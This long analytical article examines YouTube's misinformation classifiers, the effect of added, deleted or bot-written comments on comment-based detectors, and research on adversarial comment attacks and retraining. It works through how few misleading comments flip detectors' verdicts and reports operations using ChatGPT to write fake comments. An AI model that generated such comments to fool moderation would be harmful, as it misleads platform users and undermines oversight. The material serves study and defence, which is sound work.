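YouTube appeared to treat some topics more strictly than others. The audit found few recommendations of conspiracy videos about the three subjects YouTube had named in its announcement, and none about the new coronavirus. Many of the conspiracy videos it found were about lost civilisations, religious prophecies or QAnon, a theory about a secret cabal in the American government. Faddoul and colleagues conclude that what YouTube demotes depends more on policy than on technology. The evidence is weaker for the coronavirus, because the training videos can't have contained much about a disease that was only a few weeks old.

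The program was never logged in, so the audit did not measure personalized recommendations. People who often watch conspiracy videos probably saw a higher percentage of them in their recommendations than the audit measured.

### An early combination for pseudoscience

Papadamou and colleagues audited YouTube, including its personal recommendations, using a classifier that combines its signals early. They collected videos about COVID-19, vaccines, masks and the flat Earth. For each video, they used fastText to produce four lists of 300 numbers, one each for the title and description, the tags, the transcript, and the top 200 comments joined into a single text. They put the lists end to end and fed the 1,200 numbers into a neural network with layers of 256, 128, 64 and 32 units, followed by two outputs for "pseudoscience" and "other".

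A network of this size has about 351,000 weights and constants, compared with five in the final formula of Faddoul and colleagues. The network had only 5,734 labelled videos to learn from. To discourage it from memorising them, the training software ignored a random half of the units in each layer at every step.

The researchers also ran the ablation that is missing from the conspiracy study. They retrained the network with every possible combination of inputs:

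| Input | F1 with this input alone | F1 with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Transcript | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Title and description | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Tags | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| All four together | 0.74 | |

These F1 scores appear to be averages over both classes, weighted by class size. On that measure, labelling every video "other" would score 0.67, so the comments alone were almost useless and the complete classifier was only modestly better. Papadamou and colleagues conclude that all four inputs are crucial, but leaving one out lowers the score by at most 0.02, which is too small a drop to support such a strong claim without margins of error.

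Comments mattered less here than in the conspiracy study for several likely reasons. The definition of pseudoscience included meditation and astrology, and people who watch videos on those topics have no particular reason to write about secret plots. Most of the "other" videos came from the same searches and recommendations as the pseudoscientific ones, so the comments under both shared more vocabulary than comments about the Illuminati and comments about dogs. Joining 200 comments into one text may lose information that a median of separate scores keeps. The crowd workers had also agreed so little on the labels that no input could have predicted them well.

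The audit used three Google accounts, which each watched 100 videos. One account watched science, one pseudoscience and one a mixture. In December 2020, 9.8% of the unique videos on the pseudoscience account's homepage were pseudoscientific, compared with 2.4% for the science account and 1.9% for a browser without an account. A search for anti-vaccination videos returned 18% pseudoscience to the pseudoscience account and 10% to the science account. When the program followed recommendations for five steps, the shares across all topics were smaller, at 3.6% for the pseudoscience account and 1.5% for the science account. Searches for COVID-19 returned no pseudoscientific videos. Repeating the recommendation experiment in spring 2021 gave similar results.

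The researchers had removed false alarms by hand, so the main uncertainty is how many pseudoscientific videos the classifier missed. In a random 10% sample of the unflagged videos, 98% were harmless. If 2% of the unflagged videos on the science account's homepage were pseudoscientific, the true share there would be over 4% rather than 2.4%. The gap between the accounts would remain unless the classifier missed far more videos for one account than for another.

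### YouTube's own classifier

YouTube trains its classifier in much the same way as the outside researchers, but with more labels. According to YouTube's December 2019 post *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, each video gets up to nine opinions from outside evaluators, who follow public guidelines. Doctors assess videos about specific treatments. YouTube then uses models trained on the evaluators' consensus to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

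In a later post about its recommendation system, YouTube explains that evaluators consider whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant, or potentially harmful. Their answers produce a score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation. YouTube recommends borderline videos less but leaves them on the site.

Neither post lists the classifier's inputs. *YouTube vs. Conspiracy Theorists*, a summary of an article in the magazine Wired, lists them as titles, comments and the videos that people watched before or after. Neither outside team had this last signal. If viewers of the water video usually come from a video about chemtrails and go on to one about the moon landings, that is evidence about the water video even if its title and comments look harmless. The summary doesn't include how much weight comments have or how accurate the classifier is.

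YouTube's best-known result is a 70% fall in watch time between January 2019 and the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October that year. The figure in the December 2019 post covers only the time viewers in the United States spent watching borderline videos and harmful misinformation that came from recommendations of channels they did not subscribe to. *YouTube vs. Conspiracy Theorists* makes the much larger claim that the overall watch time of conspiracy videos and similar content fell by 70%. An undated YouTube leaflet omits the word "borderline", as if all viewing from such recommendations had fallen by 70%.

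The difference can be large. Suppose people watched 100 hours of borderline videos, 60 through recommendations of this kind and 40 through searches, subscriptions and links. If the 60 hours fall by 70% to 18 and the other 40 stay the same, the total falls by only 42%, to 58 hours.

YouTube attributes the result to more than 30 changes to its recommendations, so the classifier's contribution is unknown. The post does not explain how YouTube identified borderline videos when it measured their watch time. If YouTube used the same classifier, both the "before" and "after" figures would leave out the videos that the classifier missed.

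The outside audit does not contradict the 70% figure, because Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations instead of hours watched, looked only at news and information channels, and used their own definition of a conspiracy video. These differences also help explain why they found shares of 3% to 10%, while YouTube put borderline content at a fraction of 1% of American viewing, which includes music and entertainment.

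### YouTube's policy in 2025 and 2026

YouTube has since relaxed its rules on removing videos. Tubefilter's *YouTube tells moderators to ease up on political, social, and cultural content* (2025) cites a New York Times report on moderators' training materials. Moderators used to remove a video considered to be in the public interest if more than a quarter of it broke the rules, but the threshold is now half. YouTube did not announce the change publicly.

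In a September 2025 letter, lawyers for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told a US House committee that creators banned under YouTube's earlier rules on COVID-19 and election misinformation would get a chance to return, according to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*. They also said that YouTube would not let outside fact-checkers moderate content, as EMARKETER's *YouTube will reinstate accounts banned for Biden-era misinformation violations* reports. Applications opened on 9 October 2025, after YouTube had dropped several of the earlier rules, according to Bloomberg's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025). Under YouTube's published terms, creators can request a new channel one year after their ban, but not every eligible applicant will get one.

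YouTube still lists reducing recommendations of borderline content as one of its four main measures on its page about misinformation. In its report under the European Union's disinformation code for the first half of 2025, YouTube also describes removing videos that break its rules, promoting high-quality information and curbing the spread of harmful misinformation. It copied this passage from the previous report because it had nothing new to add.

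In July 2026, YouTube also excluded repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI-generated characters discuss sensitive topics from advertising revenue when channels upload them in large numbers, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026). The rule concerns how people make videos more than whether their claims are true, so it could affect a channel that produces many videos of water rumours with a synthetic narrator, but not the man with his single video.

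Outsiders can't easily observe how strictly YouTube enforces its remaining misinformation rules. Two fact-checking organisations reported more than 300 French and Spanish videos with climate misinformation to YouTube and TikTok. YouTube never answered, according to Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*. This is evidence of how YouTube handles complaints, but it could still have demoted some of the videos without telling anyone.

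Only a new audit of recommendations could show whether demotion still works, but researchers can't simply rerun the 2020 classifier, which relies on comment scores from Perspective API. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, says in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service's last day will be 31 December 2026. The dataset by Liaw and colleagues preserves Perspective scores for about 37 million comments, but nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new ones after that date.

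Even before the closure, the tone module might have given different results from those in 2020, because Google sometimes updated Perspective's model without disclosing it or numbering the versions (Hartmann, 2026). Researchers could set the tone module to zero, as Faddoul and colleagues did with missing transcripts, and lose 12% of the weight. The other three modules would still run, but their vocabulary dates from 2018 to 2020, so they would need new training videos to recognise more recent theories.

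## How changing the comments changes the verdict

A comment-based classifier scores a video partly by text that the uploader and the uploader's supporters and opponents can all change. Even if the man with the water video changed nothing in it, its score could be different next week because other people had commented. A better comment model would still have this weakness, since it would only measure the altered comments more accurately.

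Detectors for news articles have the same problem. According to Penn State's *Tricking fake news detectors with malicious user comments*, Thai Le and his colleagues showed in 2020 that outsiders can get a detector to pass a false story or flag a true one by posting malicious comments, without editing the article.

These two errors benefit different people. The man and those who believe him would like the classifier to miss his video. Anyone who wants fewer people to watch an accurate video would benefit from a flag on it, so believers in the water rumour might welcome one on the video that refutes it. The man's opponents also want a flag, but on his video, which deserves one. If they got it by altering the comments, the verdict would be correct but based on worthless evidence.

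### Adding, removing and reordering comments

Anyone with an account can comment unless the uploader has restricted commenting, but it is mostly the uploader who can remove comments. Among the people who run a channel, only the owner can delete or pin a comment, though moderators can hold one for review, according to YouTube's *Moderate comments*. Hiding a user also removes that person's earlier comments from all the channel's videos, while blocking a word affects only future comments.

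Selectively removing comments has become easier. In June 2026, YouTube introduced a search that finds comments by meaning instead of by exact words (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering*). It suggests groups of comments, such as "negative feedback", which the channel's managers can review, answer or delete together.

Most uploaders who delete comments probably want to remove spam, insults or criticism, but doing so can change the verdict in ways they did not intend. Suppose 20 of the 100 comments under the water video allege a conspiracy, 30 call the man a liar, and 50 do neither. If he deletes the 30 critical comments, the conspiratorial share rises from 20% to 29%, and a classifier based on that share becomes more likely to flag him. A classifier that treats disbelief as a warning sign becomes less likely to flag him, because the share of disbelieving comments falls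 from 30% to zero. Sincere critics can also help him by accident. If he deletes nothing and another 100 people call him a liar, the conspiratorial share falls from 20% to 10%.

Reordering matters because the classifiers described so far use at most 20 to 200 comments per video, usually those at the top. When a comment moves into this group, another drops out, so the input changes even though nobody has added or deleted anything. On a video with 10,000 comments, a limit of 200 covers 2% of them.

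Automated accounts do reach these positions. *Evolving Bots* (Na, Cho and Shin, 2023) identified 1,134 scam bots that commented on videos from 1,000 leading YouTube channels in the United States. Of these bots, 53% had at least one comment among a video's first 20, and 92% had one among the first 200. The true percentages are probably lower, because the researchers collected no more than 1,000 top-ranked comments per video and would have missed bots whose comments all ranked lower.

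### How far a share moves

The effect of altered comments on a score depends on how the classifier summarises them. The following calculations use illustrative numbers, not measurements.

If n comments have a conspiratorial share s, and someone adds k comments with a share a, the new share is

s′ = (n × s + k × a) / (n + k)

With 20 conspiratorial comments in 100, the share is 20%. After 100 harmless comments, it is 20/200, or 10%.

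A single added comment changes the share by (a − s)/(n + 1), where a is now 1 for a conspiratorial comment and 0 for a harmless one. In a thread of 100 comments, a conspiratorial comment raises a share of 5% by 0.94 percentage points, while a harmless comment lowers a share of 20% by only 0.20 points. When the cut-off is low, it is therefore easier to cause a false alarm than a miss. With a cut-off of 15%, 12 conspiratorial comments would push an accurate video with a share of 5% above the cut-off, but it would take 34 harmless ones to bring the water video down from 20% to below it. Deleting six of the water video's conspiratorial comments would also bring it below the cut-off, so an uploader who can delete comments has more power over the verdict than an outsider who can only add them.

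A single added comment can change the share most in short threads. If a video has 21 comments, the fewest that Medina Serrano and colleagues accepted, one more can raise the share by up to 4.5 percentage points. If it has 1,000, one more can raise the share by at most 0.1 points. This is a drawback for early detection, which they suggested as a use for their method, because a new video has few comments.

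A fixed window removes some of the protection that a long thread would give. If a fraction q of the comments in the window are foreign, meaning that someone added them to change the result, the share becomes (1 − q) × s + q × a, however many comments lie outside the window. One foreign comment makes up 0.5% of a window of 200 and 5% of a window of 20. The length of the thread then matters only through the ranking, because more comments compete for the same places.

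Changing the comments shifts a video's score less when the comment model is imperfect, but the verdict is no safer from manipulation, because the model's errors shrink the difference between conspiracy videos and other videos by the same factor.

### How far a median moves

Faddoul and colleagues used the median for their comment scores, which is harder to move to an extreme. As long as fewer than half of the comments come from elsewhere, the median stays between the lowest and highest scores of the original comments, though it can still move within that range.

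Suppose every foreign comment scores lower than every original one. The combined median is the point with half of all comments below it, so it lies at the original percentile p that satisfies

q + (1 − q) × p = 0.5, or p = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

If the foreign comments all score higher instead, p = 0.5 / (1 − q). With 20% foreign comments, the median can fall to the original 37.5th percentile or rise to the 62.5th. The table compares these limits with the movement of a share that starts at 20%:

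| Foreign comments | Share, if they are all harmless | Share, if they are all conspiratorial | Lowest median (original percentile) | Highest median (original percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 50th | 50th |
| 5% | 19% | 24% | 47th | 53rd |
| 10% | 18% | 28% | 44th | 56th |
| 20% | 16% | 36% | 37.5th | 62.5th |
| 33% | 13% | 47% | 25th | 75th |
| 40% | 12% | 52% | 17th | 83rd |

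A shift of a few percentiles changes the median little if the original scores are close together, but it can change it a lot if viewers are divided. Suppose 55 comments score 0.2 and 45 score 0.8, so the median is 0.2. Adding 11 comments that score at least 0.8, about a tenth of the new total, would raise the median to 0.8.

The water video shows how such a shift affects the verdict. In the earlier calculation, which used assumed weights, its median comment score was 0.60 and its final score was 0.89. Suppose the original comment scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.0 and the tone of the comments stays the same. If 20% of the comments are foreign and score low, the median drops to 0.50 and the final score to 0.74. If a third are foreign, the median drops to 0.40 and the final score to 0.50, which is the threshold. But if the original scores had all been between 0.55 and 0.65, the same share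 of foreign comments would have lowered the final score only to 0.86.

That classifier's tone module also uses standard deviations, which are less stable than medians because a few extreme values can change them considerably. If toxicity scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, replacing one comment in 200 with one that scores 1.0 raises the standard deviation to about 0.08. The effect is limited because the whole module has only 12% of the weight.

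Joining all the comments into one text, as Papadamou and colleagues did, makes a comment's influence depend on its length. In a plain average of word vectors, each word counts equally, so one comment of 300 words has as much influence as 30 comments of ten words. A share or a median taken over comments counts each comment once, whatever its length. No such formula exists for a large language model that receives comments in its prompt, so researchers have to measure its sensitivity to them by experiment.

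### Videos without comments

Turning off comments forces the classifier's designer to choose what to use in their place. In the design by Faddoul and colleagues, a missing input contributes zero, which is the average. For the water video, setting both comment modules to zero would lower the final score from 0.89 to 0.78, and the classifier would still flag the video because of the man's words.

The same rule could wrongly flag a debunking video. Suppose its snippet and transcript each score one standard deviation above average because it uses words such as "hoax". Its comments score one standard deviation below average, and their tone is average. With the same assumed weights, the final score is 0.35 and the video passes. If the uploader turns comments off to escape abuse, the score rises to 0.81 and the classifier flags the video.

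These examples show what the formula would do, but Faddoul and colleagues did not test it on videos with disabled comments, which were missing from their audit. Disabled comments are more common among conspiratorial videos, so the audit's estimates leave out some of the videos it was looking for. Treating a missing comment section as average would also ignore evidence that a video may be conspiratorial.

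Missing comments are only a weak clue, however. If 5% of videos are conspiratorial and their uploaders are twice as likely as others to turn comments off, only about 9.5% of the videos without comments are conspiratorial. Na and colleagues found no comments on 4,678 of the 50,000 videos they tried to collect, or 9.4%. YouTube had disabled comments for 30 of the 1,000 creators under its child-safety policy, which explains at most 1,500 of these videos. Na and colleagues say that the creators of the rest had removed the comments themselves.

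Hou and colleagues used the number of comments, so a zero for disabled comments had a different meaning. It was the lowest possible value, and it made videos with disabled comments look like videos that nobody wanted to comment on. Comments were disabled on 14 of the 250 videos, so the classifier could have learned something from this without distinguishing it from a lack of interest. Medina Serrano and colleagues excluded videos with few or no comments, so their accuracy does not apply to such videos.

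A missing comment section can also be temporary. According to YouTube, existing comments reappear when an uploader turns commenting back on, so a program may collect 200 comments one day and none on another. An uploader can also pause comments, which keeps existing ones visible but prevents new ones. The share of conspiratorial comments then stays roughly the same, even if later viewers would have responded differently.

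### Evidence of coordinated and automated commenting

Automated comments on YouTube date back to at least 2011. *Network Analysis of Recurring YouTube Spam Campaigns* (2012) describes campaigns from that year in which networks of fake accounts commented on popular videos, sometimes over long periods.

The best recent measurements concern scams. Na and colleagues found scam bots under 14,380 of the 45,322 videos that had comments, or 32%. This is a lower bound, since they did not design their method to find every bot. YouTube had banned only 48% of the bots after six months of monitoring, so many of the bots' comments would have been in place when an audit collected its data. Li, Rahmati and Nikiforakis collected 8.8 million comments from 20 channels over six months and found that about 10,000 accounts had posted 206,000 scam comments.

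Scam comments make up 2.3% of the comments on average, which would hardly affect most classifiers. If none of them are conspiratorial, they would lower a 20% share of conspiratorial comments to 19.5%. But the number of scam comments varies widely between videos, and a few near the top would have a larger effect in a window of 20 comments.

YouTube removes far more comments than researchers have found. It removed 1.25 billion in one quarter, which BOOM's *YouTube Removes 9.5 Million Videos, India Leads in Takedown* dates to October to December 2024. YouTube removed 82% of them as spam, misleading content or scams, and automated systems first detected 99.7%. The total includes comments that YouTube filtered as likely spam and creators did not approve. It excludes comments lost when YouTube closed the commenter's account, removed the video or disabled its comment section.

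This total does not measure attempts to mislead a classifier, because misinformation is not among the listed reasons for removing comments, and the comments that YouTube removes in time never reach an outside classifier. It also doesn't show whether spam is increasing. YouTube removed 1.9 billion comments in the last quarter of 2022, according to Google's *YouTube’s Community Guidelines Enforcement report for Q4 2022*, but a fall since then could reflect less spam, weaker filters or a change in counting. YouTube once raised a published quarterly total from 843 million to 894 million because of errors in its reporting system.

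It is harder to establish how many fake comments remain. Between September and November 2025, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies influence operations, bought fake engagement on seven platforms. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. YouTube and X removed the largest share, while TikTok left most of it in place. The comparison covers engagement in general, so YouTube may not remove fake comments at the same rate.

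Evidence of political coordination is less certain, because supporters who act together can look like a network of fake accounts. Shajari, Agarwal and Alassad (2023), in *Commenter Behavior Characterization on YouTube Channels*, analysed 596,982 comments on 20 channels that spread false views about the American military. They looked for groups of accounts that commented on the same videos, and concluded that "commenter mobs" were active and that some channels might be coordinated. But a channel's regular viewers also comment on the same videos, so overlap alone doesn't show coordination. Opponents organise too, and *TUBERAIDER* (2023) tries to trace coordinated hate attacks on YouTube videos to the online communities they came from.

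The European Platform for Democratic Elections (EPDE, 2026) found a more extreme pattern on TikTok, where 52% of 68,400 comments on political videos in Romania belonged to clusters of duplicates. EPDE suspects that networks are keeping the conversation heated, but asks whether the inauthentic accounts or the genuine supporters came first. Duplicates are only moderate evidence of automation, since real supporters also repeat slogans.

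Biro, Timofte and colleagues captured 257,667 comments from 12,558 users during 19 of Viktor Orbán's live TikTok sessions in March 2026, when he was prime minister of Hungary. They describe the commenting as a coordinated inauthentic campaign. The average of about 21 comments per user is less remarkable than under an ordinary video, because live viewers often post many short messages. In *Analysis of coordinated inauthentic behavior in Moldova*, Voinea and Ioniță examined 36,338 comments before the September 2025 parliamentary election and identified 100 inauthentic accounts.

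### Comments written by language models

Duplicate text used to be a useful sign of automation, but a language model can word every comment differently. Influence operations use such models. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI announced it had disrupted an operation it called "Sneer Review", which had used ChatGPT to write short comments for TikTok, X and other sites. OpenAI believes the operation probably originated in China.

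According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the network also wrote many of the comments under its own posts. A comment-based classifier would treat those comments as independent evidence from the audience. The network's two TikTok videos received 25,000 likes in total.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation, which invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The accounts used ChatGPT to help manage interactions on several platforms and to process lists of X and YouTube links. This is weaker evidence about YouTube comments, because the accounts may have processed the links without commenting on the videos.

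Generated comments might also rank well. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), a model tuned to write engaging comments had a predicted engagement score of 7.25, against 2.20 for a baseline model. Real viewers might have responded differently.

A classifier can't simply discard every comment that a language model wrote. YouTube offers creators AI-written replies to their viewers, and 404 Media's *YouTube “Enhances” Comment Section With AI-Generated Nonsense* found that these could be misleading or nonsensical. The classifier of Faddoul and colleagues did not use replies, so these would not have affected it, but viewers may also use a language model to translate or tidy up a sincere comment.

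### Fooling viewers or fooling a classifier

None of these cases shows that anyone altered comments to change a misinformation classifier's verdict. The scam bots' operators wanted viewers' money or personal details, and the political networks apparently wanted to influence opinion or make a position look popular. Faddoul and colleagues came closest when they suggested, without testing it, that creators had found ways around YouTube's moderation, but they did not mention comments as the method.

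The lack of documented cases is not strong evidence that nobody has tried. Researchers can see comments but seldom know why people posted them, and outsiders can't check whether YouTube's verdict on a video changed. YouTube's secrecy also makes an attempt less attractive, because the people behind it would not know how much weight YouTube gives to comments or whether the attempt had worked.

YouTube's *Spam Policy* prohibits manipulating the platform in ways that mislead its users, whether or not the aim is to hide a video from a classifier, and it covers comments and coordinated networks of channels. If 20% of a video's 100 comments are conspiratorial, adding 100 harmless ones halves that share, whether they come from scammers, a fan club or someone trying to fool the classifier.

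## Experiments with manipulated comments, and training detectors to resist them

No published experiment appears to have altered the comments under videos and measured how often this changed a misinformation classifier's output. The existing experiments added comments to news articles or replies to social media posts.

The closest test on videos concerns scams. In *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), language models used a video's frames, title, description and transcript to judge whether it was a scam, then judged it again with arguments for the wrong answer alongside it. The arguments contained no invented facts but gave a misleading interpretation of what was in the video, as viewers' comments often do. However, they formed a short debate, which is very different from a comment section, and the test provides little evidence about classifiers that count words or conspiratorial comments.

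Detectors for articles, posts and videos are all vulnerable to manipulated comments, but the size of the effect measured on articles and posts can't be assumed to apply to videos. Video classifiers may also use sound and engagement counts. They typically take 20 to 200 comments per video, compared with an average of between 6 and 27 per item in two of the main studies of articles and posts.

### The effect of a single comment

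In a 2020 experiment, Thai Le and his colleagues used artificial comments to mislead five neural-network detectors more than 93% of the time, according to Penn State. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, by Koren, Underwood and colleagues, tested real comments taken from other articles. They added one comment to each article that a detector had classified correctly and counted how many verdicts changed. Real comments changed at least as many verdicts as artificial ones in nearly every case. The full journal article was published in 2025.

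The least accurate of their three detectors (69%) was the easiest to mislead. The other two were both more than 80% accurate, but dEFEND, designed to detect fake news, resisted manipulated comments better than a general RoBERTa classifier. Accuracy on ordinary comments therefore only partly predicts resistance to manipulated ones. The detectors were also easier to mislead on articles that had no comments before the manipulated ones were added, so newly uploaded videos without comments may also be vulnerable.

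In *A New Attack Surface*, Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) continued this work with the same three detectors. They report that natural-sounding artificial comments changed the detectors' verdicts at least as often as earlier methods did.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary-Aware Rumor Detection*, published more detailed figures. Their detector sorted Twitter conversations into rumours and non-rumours, where a rumour is an unverified claim that may turn out to be true. They added one misleading reply to each conversation, then retrained the detector on such conversations and tested it again. The table gives its accuracy:

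| Dataset | Original replies | One misleading reply added | One added, after retraining | Original replies, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 93.5% | 71.1% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Twitter16 | 90.2% | 59.8% | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Pheme | 84.8% | 74.9% | 82.5% | 83.9% |

About 75% of the conversations in Twitter15 and Twitter16 are rumours. With one misleading reply, the detector was therefore less accurate on both datasets than a program that labels every conversation a rumour.

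A Twitter15 conversation has about 27 replies on average. Adding one reply to a conversation of that length could change the share of replies of a given kind, such as conspiratorial ones, by at most 3.6 percentage points. A neural network has no such limit, because it can weight one reply far more heavily than the others.

However, the success rates that Song and colleagues report, 29% for Twitter15 and 25% for Pheme, are too high. They are the detector's error rates after the reply was added, so they include posts it had already got wrong. The fall in accuracy implies that the reply changed at least 24% of the correct verdicts on Twitter15 and at least 12% on Pheme. The true rates could be somewhat higher if the reply also corrected some mistakes.

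Ordinary replies can have the same effect. In *Beyond Detection*, Chang, Song and colleagues (2023) found that about 19% of the posts in Twitter15 had at least one genuine reply that shifted a detector's predicted probability by more than 0.5, which can reverse its classification.

Retraining restored nearly all the accuracy lost to misleading replies, and lowered accuracy on the original replies by less than one percentage point. But Song and colleagues kept the source of the misleading replies fixed while they retrained the detector. Those replies had misled the old detector, and someone who wanted to mislead the new one could look for others.

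### Three kinds of misleading comment

In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of misleading comment and used the differences to guide how they retrained detectors. They used two datasets from the Chinese microblogging service Weibo, Weibo16 and Weibo20, and an English one, RumourEval-19, with posts from Twitter and Reddit. Together, the three contain 4,964 items, each labelled real or fake.

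Tong and colleagues used three language models to write three kinds of comments, which distort facts, use faulty reasoning, or manipulate emotions such as fear and distrust. Two annotators checked a sample of 540 and accepted 91% as relevant, natural and of the intended kind.

The researchers tested four language models, five existing detectors and a detector of their own. These are the macro F1 scores on Weibo16 for seven of the ten:

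| Detector | Original comments | Misleading comments added | Misleading comments, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.831 | 0.282 | 0.716 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.895 | 0.366 | 0.578 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
| ARG | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.820 |
| L-Defense | 0.882 | 0.706 | 0.759 |
| dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| CogniDir | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |

With the misleading comments, Qwen2.5-32B and Dual-CAN scored below 0.38, the score for labelling every item real. Dual-CAN and dEFEND had almost the same score on the original comments, but Dual-CAN's score fell three times as much as dEFEND's. GenFEND, which adds generated comments to the real ones, also lost more than a third of its score.

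Qwen's figures are less reliable than the others. In the main experiment, the language models chose their words with a little randomness. When Tong and colleagues removed it, Qwen's score with misleading comments rose from 0.282 to 0.495, and its drop from the score with the original comments shrank from 0.55 to 0.31. They consider their conclusions stable because the scores on Weibo16 changed by only 0.004 on average, but increases and decreases cancel out in this average. Qwen's average change is exactly zero, although one of its three scores rose by 0.213 and another fell by 0.187.

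Qwen's score after retraining is also hard to interpret. The paper describes the four language models as working without any training on these datasets, so it is unclear what the retraining involved.

Misleading comments made GenFEND flag real items as fake and pass fake items as real, and neither error was consistently easier to cause. Among the items it had previously classified correctly on Weibo16, the comments made it flag 36% of the real ones and pass 48% of the fake ones. On Weibo20, the figures were 39% and 32%.

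Tong and colleagues report that emotional comments misled detectors most often, with an average success rate of 28%, compared with 24% for bad reasoning and 21% for distorted facts. They suggest, but did not test, that the rest of the text helps a detector discount a false detail, while an emotional comment changes the tone of the whole discussion. Some of the emotional comments allege cover-ups, so under a video they would also raise the share of conspiratorial comments.

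Those rates probably overstate the effect of all three kinds. They are averages over tests with different numbers of added comments. The published success rate rises from 14.5% with no misleading comments to 28.7% with three, but the rate with no added comments should be zero, since success means that an added comment changed a correct verdict. The researchers may have counted errors the detector would have made anyway. If so, three comments raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points.

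Adding misleading comments also increases the number of comments, which can itself affect detection. *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts* (2025), a study of early rumour detection, found that detectors did significantly worse when the numbers of comments in training and testing differed. Adding the same number of harmless comments would show how much of the damage comes from the content of the misleading ones. The number can hardly explain the result of the experiment by Song and colleagues, because they added only one reply to each conversation.

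### How the retraining works

Adversarial training means training a classifier on manipulated examples with correct labels. A real article with comments calling it a hoax is still labeled "real", and training adjusts the classifier's weights so that it predicts that label more often. The simplest version uses a fixed mixture of examples throughout. Tong and colleagues adjust the mixture after every round so that the classifier trains more on the comments that mislead it most.

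Their detector uses BERT, a transformer from 2018, to turn the article and each comment into a list of numbers. Another layer adjusts each list based on the others, and a small network turns the result into a verdict. The first round of training uses the three kinds of comment in equal proportions.

After each round, the researchers test the detector on three validation sets, each with only one kind of misleading comment. For each set, they record the accuracy, a, and the geometric mean, q, of the probabilities that the detector gave to the correct labels. If it gave the correct labels of three items probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, q is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, which is 0.6. A single confident mistake lowers q sharply, so q can reveal weaknesses that accuracy misses.

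The two numbers are combined into a vulnerability score:

s = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

The logarithm is the natural one. Each kind of comment's share of the next round is its s + 1 divided by the sum of s + 1 over all three kinds. Adding 1 guarantees that no kind disappears from training. The researchers then draw new comments in these proportions, train for another round, and repeat.

In the first round that Tong and colleagues plotted, the accuracies were 0.82 for distorted facts, 0.69 for bad reasoning and 0.59 for emotional comments. The values of q in this example are assumed:

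| Kind of comment | a | q | s | s + 1 | Share in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted facts | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.485 | 1.485 | 31% |
| Bad reasoning | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.637 | 1.637 | 34% |
| Emotional | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 1.693 | 35% |

The detector makes more than twice as many mistakes with emotional comments as with distorted facts, but the shares differ by only four percentage points.

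Rounding removes even this difference. Each item has room for six misleading comments, so the three kinds would get 1.85, 2.04 and 2.11 before rounding. The paper rounds all three down, then gives the remaining place to the kind with the largest fractional part, distorted facts. The detector therefore trains on two comments of each kind, as it did in the first round. Leaving out the "+ 1" would change the shares to 27%, 35% and 38% but still give two of each. The scores would have to be much further apart, for example 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, to give one, two and three comments.

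The score can also fall as the detector becomes less accurate. This happens when q is below 0.5, while at q = 0.5, s is 0.693 whatever the accuracy. If the detector misclassified every item with emotional comments and gave the correct labels a probability of only 0.1, s would be 0.105, and emotional comments would get the smallest share in the next round. The accuracies that Tong and colleagues measured make such an extreme case unlikely, but the formula does not reliably measure vulnerability.

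### What the retraining achieved

On Weibo16, retraining raised the CogniDir detector's score in the presence of misleading comments from 0.792 to 0.945, recovering 94% of the drop from its original 0.955. The score rose from 0.728 to 0.947 on Weibo20 and from 0.552 to 0.812 on RumourEval-19. During training, validation accuracy rose most for emotional comments, from 0.59 to 0.82, and the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest kinds of comments shrank from 0.23 to 0.08.

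This is good evidence that training on misleading comments helps against similar ones. GenFEND also recovered most of its loss, although dEFEND hardly improved. The evidence that the changing mixture helps is much weaker. When Tong and colleagues replaced the vulnerability scores with random ones, the score on Weibo16 fell from 0.945 to 0.821. When they calculated the shares with softmax, another way of turning scores into proportions, it fell to 0.855. These losses are large for changes that should be small. In the worked example, the standard form of softmax gives shares of 29%, 34% and 36%, which still round to two comments of each kind.

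The three versions must therefore have differed more than the formulas suggest, or something else changed between the runs. Training with equal shares from beginning to end would settle the question, but the ablation doesn't include it. If this training also reached about 0.945, researchers could leave out the scores and the formula.

The test sets are small, with 182 items for Weibo16, 296 for Weibo20 and 55 for RumourEval-19. On Weibo16, the retrained detector classified 94.7% of items correctly, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. On RumourEval-19, where only 16 of the 55 items were fake, it classified 46 items correctly, or 84%, with a margin of about 10 points.

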